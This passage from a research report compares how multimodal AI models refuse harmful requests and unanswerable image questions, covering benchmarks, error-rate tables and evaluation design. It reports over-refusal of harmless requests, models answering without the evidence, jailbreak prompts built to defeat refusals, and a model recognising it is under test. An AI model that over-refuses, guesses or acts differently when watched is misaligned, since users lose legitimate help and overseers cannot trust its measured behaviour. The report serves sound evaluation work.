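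Part of the weakness may come from the scoring. *Think in Safety* (2025) points out that MSSBench's automatic scoring marks some good answers in safe scenes as wrong because they include a safety reminder. One such answer recommended a heavy-duty drill and told the user to put safety first.

Size did matter when Ma and colleagues trained the models. They gave each one a small add-on that redirects harmful responses and, in one version, left it on all the time. MSSBench accuracy rose by 13.8 points for the 9B model, 6.0 for the 4B and 1.4 for the 2B, while XSTest accuracy fell by 9.2, 10.4 and 18.5 points, respectively. The largest model gained the most and lost the least, so a larger model may learn to use the scene more easily even if it does not do so unprompted.

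### How far safety learned from text carries over to images

Developers often do most of a multimodal model's safety training on text. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models and found that the resulting safety behaviour did not carry over reliably to requests that combine text and images.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) asked five recent open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to caption safe and unsafe images. The models refused to caption 0.2% to 22.9% of the unsafe images and at most 0.5% of the safe ones. These rates are low, but refusing to caption an unsafe image is not always right. D'Incà and colleagues count such a refusal as a success, whereas Ren and colleagues count refusing to describe harmful text in an image as over-refusal.

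The researchers then computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless text prompts alone. In most layers, strengthening this direction while a model processed images made it refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. Some of what the model had learned about harm from text therefore also applied to images.

However, any image, safe or unsafe, tended to push the hidden states towards refusal. Strengthening the direction in one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe requests. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average hidden state for plain, randomly coloured images. With this correction and a method for choosing the layer and strength, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2%, and 2.2% of safe images, up from 0.1%. Achieving the same rise for unsafe images just by lowering the threshold for refusal should have made the model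 refuse about 11% of safe images, so its hidden states evidently already contained information about harm in images that had not been affecting its refusals.

### Safe responses and the evidence behind them

A model can respond safely for the wrong reason, such as by refusing the poison instructions because it dislikes the word "page" in the request. Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, tested for this with 1,181 combinations of text and image. For each, they recorded the right decision (answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse) and the evidence that justifies it. They tested every model in three ways:

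- They sent the request normally and recorded the response.
- They asked the model to report the relevant text, the relevant part of the image, how the two combine and how a model should respond.
- They sent altered versions, 2,452 in all, many with the dangerous element removed.

GPT-5.4 helped write the reference annotations and also judged the responses. Its judgments matched human judgments on 92.5% of decisions about the normal responses in a sample of 200.

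Across 11 models, the decision was correct and the account of the evidence was complete in 9.8% of cases. In another 29.8%, the decision was correct but the account was incomplete or wrong. The 29.8% figure may overstate how often models were right by luck, because the evidence a model reports may not be what influenced its response.

The table shows the models for which size or general capability can be compared.

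| Model | Unsafe requests answered | Correct decision, all requests | Source of risk identified | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.0% | 52.8% | 36.1% | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.0% | 50.3% | 43.8% | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 38.7% | 51.9% | 48.0% | 71.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 33.4% | 25.0% | 53.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 60.2% | 35.6% | 40.3% | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 44.0% | 57.8% | 69.1 |
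| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.7% | 41.5% | 50.8% | 75.1 |

In both open families, the larger models were better at identifying the source of the risk and reporting the evidence, but their decisions barely improved. The 235B version of Qwen3-VL answered more unsafe requests than the 4B version, though the 6.7-point difference may be partly due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered the fewest unsafe requests, but 29.6% of its cases were over-refusals. It recognized 77.9% of the unsafe requests, and when Li and Liu removed the danger from those, it still treated 25.1% of them as unsafe. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision recognized only 37.0% of the unsafe requests and still treated 3.6% of those as unsafe after the same change. Treating the 25.1% and 3.6% as over-refusal rates gives a d′ of about 1.4 for Claude and 1.5 for Doubao. These estimates are rough because the over-refusal rates cover only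 requests that each model had recognized as unsafe, but they suggest that the two models differ mainly in how readily they treat a request as unsafe.

### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions compared

Better perception should help with both kinds of refusal, but poor perception seems to be only part of the problem with harmful requests. On EviSafe, the 11 models averaged about 71 out of 100 for reporting the relevant text and part of the image, but only 44 for explaining how the two combine and 51 for saying how a model should respond. In 16.2% of cases, the models described the evidence mostly correctly but their normal response was still wrong. Models that detect missing evidence and answer anyway fail in a similar way.

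Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of refusal on the same models. Their benchmark, KoNA, has 300 test images for each of five kinds of request, including harmful requests and questions about details that are hidden or blurred. Each image comes with a simple request that calls for refusal or correction, a compound request that adds a harmless part, and a version that the model can answer in full. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and its judgments matched people's 94.8% of the time.

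| Model | Harmful requests refused | Hidden details declined | Answerable requests answered | Harmful part refused, harmless part answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 20% | 27% | 77% | 2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 56% | 42% | 87% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43% | 32% | 73% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 80% | 89% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 47% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 58% | 95% | 91% |

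In both open families, the larger model refused more harmful requests, declined more questions about hidden details and answered more of the answerable requests. Simply refusing more readily would not have increased the number of answerable requests answered, so this is the best evidence that size can improve both kinds of refusal within a family. However, the size differences are very large, and some of the gain on answerable requests may come from better answers rather than fewer over-refusals.

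Refusals of unanswerable questions and of harmful requests are less closely linked across developers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B declined far more questions about hidden details than GPT-5 but refused far fewer harmful requests. The correlation between the two rates is 0.60, but with only six models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 0.95. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision had the highest refusal rate on MoHoBench's unanswerable questions and also refused more than a third of DUAL-Bench's harmful-text images. A generally low threshold for refusing would explain both results, and so would the internal direction that the two kinds of refusal share in text-only models.

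GPT-5 seems to respond mainly to what the user wants, which would explain why it scores 91% on KoNA's compound harmful requests but has a safe-completion rate of only 2.2% on DUAL-Bench. In KoNA, the user asks for something harmful, such as help with a theft, whereas in DUAL-Bench the user asks only for a description and the harmful words are in the image. Responding to what the user wants is a reasonable policy, even though it scores badly on DUAL-Bench.

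Larger models also followed instructions about partial refusal better. When Kim and colleagues instructed models on when to refuse, Qwen2.5-VL-72B handled 86% of the compound harmful requests correctly and InternVL3-78B handled 56%, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1% for InternVL3-2B. After training on 1,300 examples, the two small models handled 98% and 97% correctly, but the share of answerable requests they answered fell by 2 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7 for InternVL3-2B. When the researchers left answerable examples out of the first training stage and skipped the second stage, those shares fell to 53% and 38%.

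Asking the older open models to reason step by step mostly made them worse at refusing harmful requests. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's refusal rate fell from 60% to 34%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell from 43% to 7%. InternVL3-78B stayed at 56%, and GPT-5, which already reasons before answering, barely changed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also declined fewer questions about hidden details, down from 80% to 65%.

Models trained to reason may behave differently. On unanswerable questions about long videos, *VirtueBench* (2026) found that reasoning versions mostly refused more accurately than non-reasoning versions, though Qwen3-VL-32B was an exception. The models were explicitly instructed to be honest, and Qwen3-VL's refusal accuracy fell noticeably without that instruction.

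## How to test refusal in frontier models

Outside researchers often test models that newer ones have replaced or will soon replace. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, for example, came out in January 2026, and both OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. For a new model, the first refusal results usually come from its developer's system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities and safety tests.

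### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra, the most capable model the company has broadly released, and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In one test, OpenAI sent the models disallowed requests that combined text and images, and measured how often they responded safely. Astra generally did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol and Luna scored about the same as their predecessors, except on erotic content, where both improved.

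Models should not fulfil any of the requests in this test, so it cannot detect over-refusal of harmless requests about images. The test may also be too easy to reveal differences between good models. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects published results, lists scores between 93.5% and 100% for GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5 on what appears to be the same test. GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, had the highest score for hateful content.

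The image test does not include questions that are unanswerable from the image. A text test of Astra comes closer to measuring evidence-based refusal. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and measured how often they failed to mention that it was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. But noticing that a tool is unavailable is probably easier than noticing that a label in a photograph is too small to read.

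OpenAI does report both kinds of error for its general safety tests. It describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over its predecessors, meaning it handles harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. However, Astra's over-refusal rate in biology rose slightly. SecureBio, an outside organization, also tested Astra on biology requests with its own test, BioTIER. The table gives a rough d′ for each pair of rates. OpenAI's figures are for safe responses, some of which are not refusals.

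| Test and model | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 8.3% | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% | 4.9 |
| BioTIER, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| BioTIER, GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 2.6 |

In OpenAI's test, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at telling severe requests from harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, it seems only to have refused more readily. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different requests, and OpenAI tested the model alone while SecureBio tested it together with its safeguards, which can block a response the model would have given. Anyone who read only the refusal rates for harmful requests would have seen a clear improvement in both tests.

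Anthropic's recent cards also describe both kinds of error. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5's results on cyber-related coding requests look more like a change of threshold, since Anthropic reports that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often.

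Anthropic deliberately accepted some over-refusal in Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model has stronger cyber capabilities, the company set a wider safety margin for its classifiers, separate programs that can block a request. They block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. None of these findings separates requests with images from those without.

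### Matching questions and images

To measure both errors, a test needs answerable and unanswerable questions that differ as little as possible in other ways. One solution is to pair every question with two images. In one photograph of the pharmacy, the pharmacist stands in front of the shelf and hides the bottles. In another, the shelf is in full view, but she is bending down behind the counter with only the top of her head showing. The right response to each question then depends on the photograph:

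| Question | Pharmacist in front of the shelf | Pharmacist behind the counter |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the pharmacist's coat? | Answer | Decline |
| How many bottles are on the shelf? | Decline | Answer |

A model that decides from the question alone or the photograph alone will be right half the time. To do better, it has to compare the two. Most existing benchmarks keep only one of the two inputs the same across paired cases. For instance, AbstainEQA pairs two versions of a question with the same video, while MSSBench pairs the same request with safe and dangerous scenes.

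This design doesn't suit every question. If the customer's illness is never visible in a photograph, a second image can make the question answerable only by changing the scene considerably, for instance by adding a legible diagnosis. The test would also need some shifted in-context questions.

### Questions without images

Removing the images is a simple way to check whether a question's wording reveals that it is unanswerable. When Zhu and colleagues did this with MMOOC, Gemma-4-26B refused 92% of the questions, o1 refused 78%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%. All 18 models' refusal rates are even whole percentages, so this test probably also used about 50 questions per model.

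Refusing is correct when the image is missing. Across the 18 models, the refusal rate without images correlates with the out-of-context score on open-ended questions (correlation 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.85). The correlation is 0.61 without Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose MMOOC scores are doubtful.

This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Some models may be more sensitive to missing evidence, whether the whole image is missing or only a detail. Alternatively, some models may refuse more readily in general, which would also raise their refusal rates in both tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such general caution, or cues in the wording of the questions, could explain the high refusal rates without images.

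Refusal without images has a weak positive correlation with scores on the open-ended answerable questions (about 0.29, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.67). This doesn't rule out that refusing too readily lowers those scores, because the interval includes negative values and differences in general ability could hide the effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, rarely refuses without an image and also does badly on the answerable questions, which pushes the correlation up.

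Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 20% of the questions without images but 42% of the open-ended out-of-context questions with images. If the questions were comparable, it must have used the images to find some of the defects. Ministral-3-14B did the opposite, refusing 84% without images but about 34% with them. It seems to detect a missing image but often fails to detect a smaller gap in the evidence.

Also testing answerable questions without their images would help separate these explanations. The table shows what a model would do if it followed each strategy perfectly.

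| Strategy | Answerable, with image | Answerable, no image | Unanswerable, with image | Unanswerable, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether the evidence is there | Answers | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Checks only whether there is an image | Answers | Declines | Answers | Declines |
| Goes by the wording | Answers | Answers | Declines | Declines |
| Refuses everything | Declines | Declines | Declines | Declines |

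MMOOC's published refusal rates without images cannot distinguish the four strategies, because all of them lead to refusal when an unanswerable question comes without its image. Real models will probably mix several strategies, but comparing the four refusal rates would show which strategy is strongest.

### Images without questions

Images can also reveal the right response. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested four benchmarks for this by training probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether a question was answerable. One probe used only the question, including any answer options, and another used only the image. The table shows their accuracy on each full benchmark, then on the category where they were most accurate.

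| Benchmark | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% / 61.5% | 52.6% / 58.1% |
| Miyai and colleagues' benchmark | 90.2% / 99.8% | 54.4% / 74.7% |
| TUBench | 68.7% / 77.9% | 60.9% / 99.7% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% / 50.0% | 47.6% / 48.8% |

The 99.7% figure comes from TUBench's questions about tables. TUBench created the unanswerable versions by blanking out cells, so the probe only had to learn that a blank cell meant an unanswerable question. A model trained on these examples could learn the same rule and decline any question about a table with a blank cell, even if the answer was in another cell. Adding questions about the filled cells of the same tables would show whether a model does this.

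A task can be sound even if a question-only probe scores high on it. In one of Miyai and colleagues' tasks, the answer options belong to a different question, so a reader can see the problem without the image. Detecting this mismatch is reasonable to test, but success is a poor measure of whether a model can detect missing visual evidence.

The near-chance scores on VAD-R are only weakly reassuring because the researchers had already used a question-only probe on the same Qwen model to remove predictable questions. A similar probe was bound to do badly on the rest. A probe built on another model might detect cues that this one missed. Using several kinds of probe, including a simple one based on word counts, would make the check stronger.

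### Recording what the model did and why

Removing shortcuts makes the questions fairer, but an evaluator still has to interpret the responses. A good test would record the type of each refusal and count mixed responses separately. The evaluator should also check the stated reason against the known defect. If a question asks about a shelf that is hidden in the photograph, a model that says "the photograph is too blurry" has refused for the wrong reason.

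Evaluators should give each model the questions in several formats. If the instructions are part of the test, evaluators should try them both before and after the question, with wording that fits each position, because moving an instruction can change how often a model refuses. Asking separately whether each question is answerable would show whether a model that guessed had detected the problem.

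Testers also need to record the type of access, the system prompt, the reasoning effort and any classifiers that were running, because a refusal rate means little without them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see, than with no system prompt. OpenAI reports that, with standard access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate how a software flaw could be exploited. With the access OpenAI gives approved security workers, it completed 92%.

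Frontier models may also recognize that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those simulations did not test refusal, but a model might well recognize a refusal test from a long run of strange questions about photographs. Mixing a small share of unanswerable questions into ordinary ones would be more realistic.

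### Sample sizes and errors by the judge

The number of questions a test needs depends on the size of the difference it should detect. Assuming independent samples, an evaluator needs about 120 unanswerable questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 70% to 85%. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 10% with the same probability requires about 430 answerable questions per model.

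Comparing very low refusal rates takes many more requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 6,800 requests per model. A test with harder requests would need fewer, because models make more mistakes on them.

Several questions about one image do not count as fully independent, because a model that misreads the image may get all of them wrong. Suresh and colleagues had 900 questions but only 176 images, so they calculated their confidence intervals with an image-clustered bootstrap:

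1. Draw 176 images at random from the set, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the questions about each image drawn, and calculate the change in refusal between two conditions.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

By this method, the evidence instruction raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 27.0 points (interval 23.8 to 30.2) when placed before the question. Using the same questions in both conditions also reduces the noise from questions that are easy or hard for every model.

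A judge model can introduce errors that a larger sample will not remove. If r is the true refusal rate, f is the share of answers that the judge mistakes for refusals, and g is the share of refusals that it mistakes for answers, then

measured refusal rate = r(1 − g) + (1 − r)f

If a judge mislabels 3% of refusals as non-refusals and 3% of non-refusals as refusals, it will measure a true refusal rate of 50% correctly, because the errors cancel out, but it will measure a true over-refusal rate of 1% as about 4%. MMOOC's judges agreed with people on 96.8% of refusal decisions. That is accurate enough for the refusal rates in that benchmark, but it would not be for over-refusal rates near 1%.

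People should check the judge separately on answers and refusals, and on each model's responses, since it may grade one model's style more accurately than another's. They should also check extra examples of rare cases, such as mixed responses, because a random sample may contain very few. Publishing the raw responses would let others find faults in the testing. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on a health benchmark after discovering it had run the test with the wrong settings.

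### Isolating the effect of size

Even a well-measured difference between two models does not show that size caused it. The best comparison would use at least three dense models of different sizes from one family, with the same architecture, training data and post-training. Researchers can approximate this with open families such as Qwen3-VL, but they cannot check that all the models were trained the same way.

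Developers are in a much better position because they could post-train several model sizes the same way and test each before and after. If, before post-training, a larger model's hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than a smaller model's did, scale would be a plausible cause. If the models differed only afterwards, post-training would be the more likely explanation, although a larger model may also learn more from the same examples.

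Using the same training settings for every model size can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that works for a small model may be wrong for a large one. A developer could keep the training examples the same and tune the settings for each size on separate questions. Repeating the post-training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

### Choosing between two models

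A sound test gives two error rates, but the better choice of model also depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant that answers questions about photographs of medicines, and is choosing between two invented models, A and B. Model A refuses 90% of unanswerable questions and 40% of answerable ones. Model B refuses 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. Suppose also that 5% of the questions customers ask are unanswerable.

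| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 450 | 350 |
| Missed refusals | 50 | 150 |
| Answerable questions answered | 5,700 | 9,025 |
| Over-refusals | 3,800 | 475 |

Only about 11% of A's refusals are warranted, compared with 42% of B's. Customers might soon learn to ignore A's refusals or stop using it. A does miss 100 fewer refusals than B, but it also makes 3,325 more over-refusals. It is therefore the better choice only if a missed refusal is more than 33.25 times as harmful as an over-refusal.

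More generally, if π is the share of questions that are unanswerable, A is better when

cost of a missed refusal / cost of an over-refusal > (ORR_A − ORR_B)(1 − π) / [(RR_A − RR_B)π]

If only 1% of questions were unanswerable, model A would be the better choice only if a missed refusal were more than about 173 times as harmful as refusing an answerable question. On a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the threshold would be 1.75 times. Such a benchmark measures both error rates well, but its overall score can favour the wrong model for a product where unanswerable questions are rare.

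The table below gives the weighted total of errors per 10,000 questions, counting each over-refusal as 1. The last column shows B's total if its developer could set the threshold to minimize it, assuming the equal-width bell curves of signal-detection theory.

| Cost of a missed refusal | Model A | Model B | B with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,050 | 1,225 | about 1,220 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 3,475 | about 2,710 |
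| 50 | 6,300 | 7,975 | about 4,060 |

If a missed refusal is 20 times as bad as an over-refusal, B is the better choice, and refusing more readily would improve it further. If it is 50 times as bad, A is better than the current B, but B with a lower refusal threshold would be much better than either. The pharmacy chain should therefore ask whether it can adjust B before choosing A.

Some developers build more than one refusal threshold into their models. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra with a stricter refusal setting for higher-risk users. Customers without such a setting can try to change the threshold with an instruction, but they would have to measure again how often the model refuses safe requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

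The harm from a wrong guess may also vary between questions. Guessing the colour of a bottle is usually harmless, but guessing the dose on a blurred label could injure someone. The chain could set a stricter threshold for questions about doses than for those about packaging, or send unclear labels to a pharmacist.

### What an older or smaller model can predict

Thorough refusal results for a model's predecessor help developers decide what to test in the new model, since a weakness with blurred text or compound requests may still be there. They are much less useful for predicting error rates. For example, in OpenAI's biology test, over-refusal fell from 8.3% to 1.1% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 2.2% in Astra.

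Changes in safety training can make older results almost irrelevant. OpenAI tested several models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI generated the prompts specifically to jailbreak older models.

The same problem can affect any test built from an earlier model's mistakes. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a random 20% of requests. The new model will succeed on 80% of the requests that the old one failed, even though it is no better overall. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around requests that its existing models handled badly, so these benchmarks are better for finding remaining problems than for measuring progress. A fairer comparison would use requests chosen without looking at either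 model's responses.

A smaller model from the same family with the same post-training is probably a better guide, but mainly to discrimination, which is how well a model separates answerable from unanswerable questions. In most of the families tested, the larger model did this at least as well as the smaller one, so a developer could treat the smaller model's d′ as a tentative minimum for the larger one. This minimum may not always hold, since the 30B Qwen3-VL model did worse than the 8B on both answerable and unanswerable open-ended questions in MMOOC.

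Neither error rate has a similar minimum or maximum, because the refusal threshold can move in either direction. On AbstainEQA, the largest Qwen3-VL Thinking model had the highest d′ of its series but declined the fewest unanswerable questions. Smaller models can also be more cautious. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

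Before release, a developer should run both answerable and unanswerable questions on the new model, in the settings customers will use. Rerunning the older model on the same questions, with the same judge, is better than relying on its published scores. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores between system cards because its policies, graders and test questions change. The developer should also check which individual responses changed between the two models.
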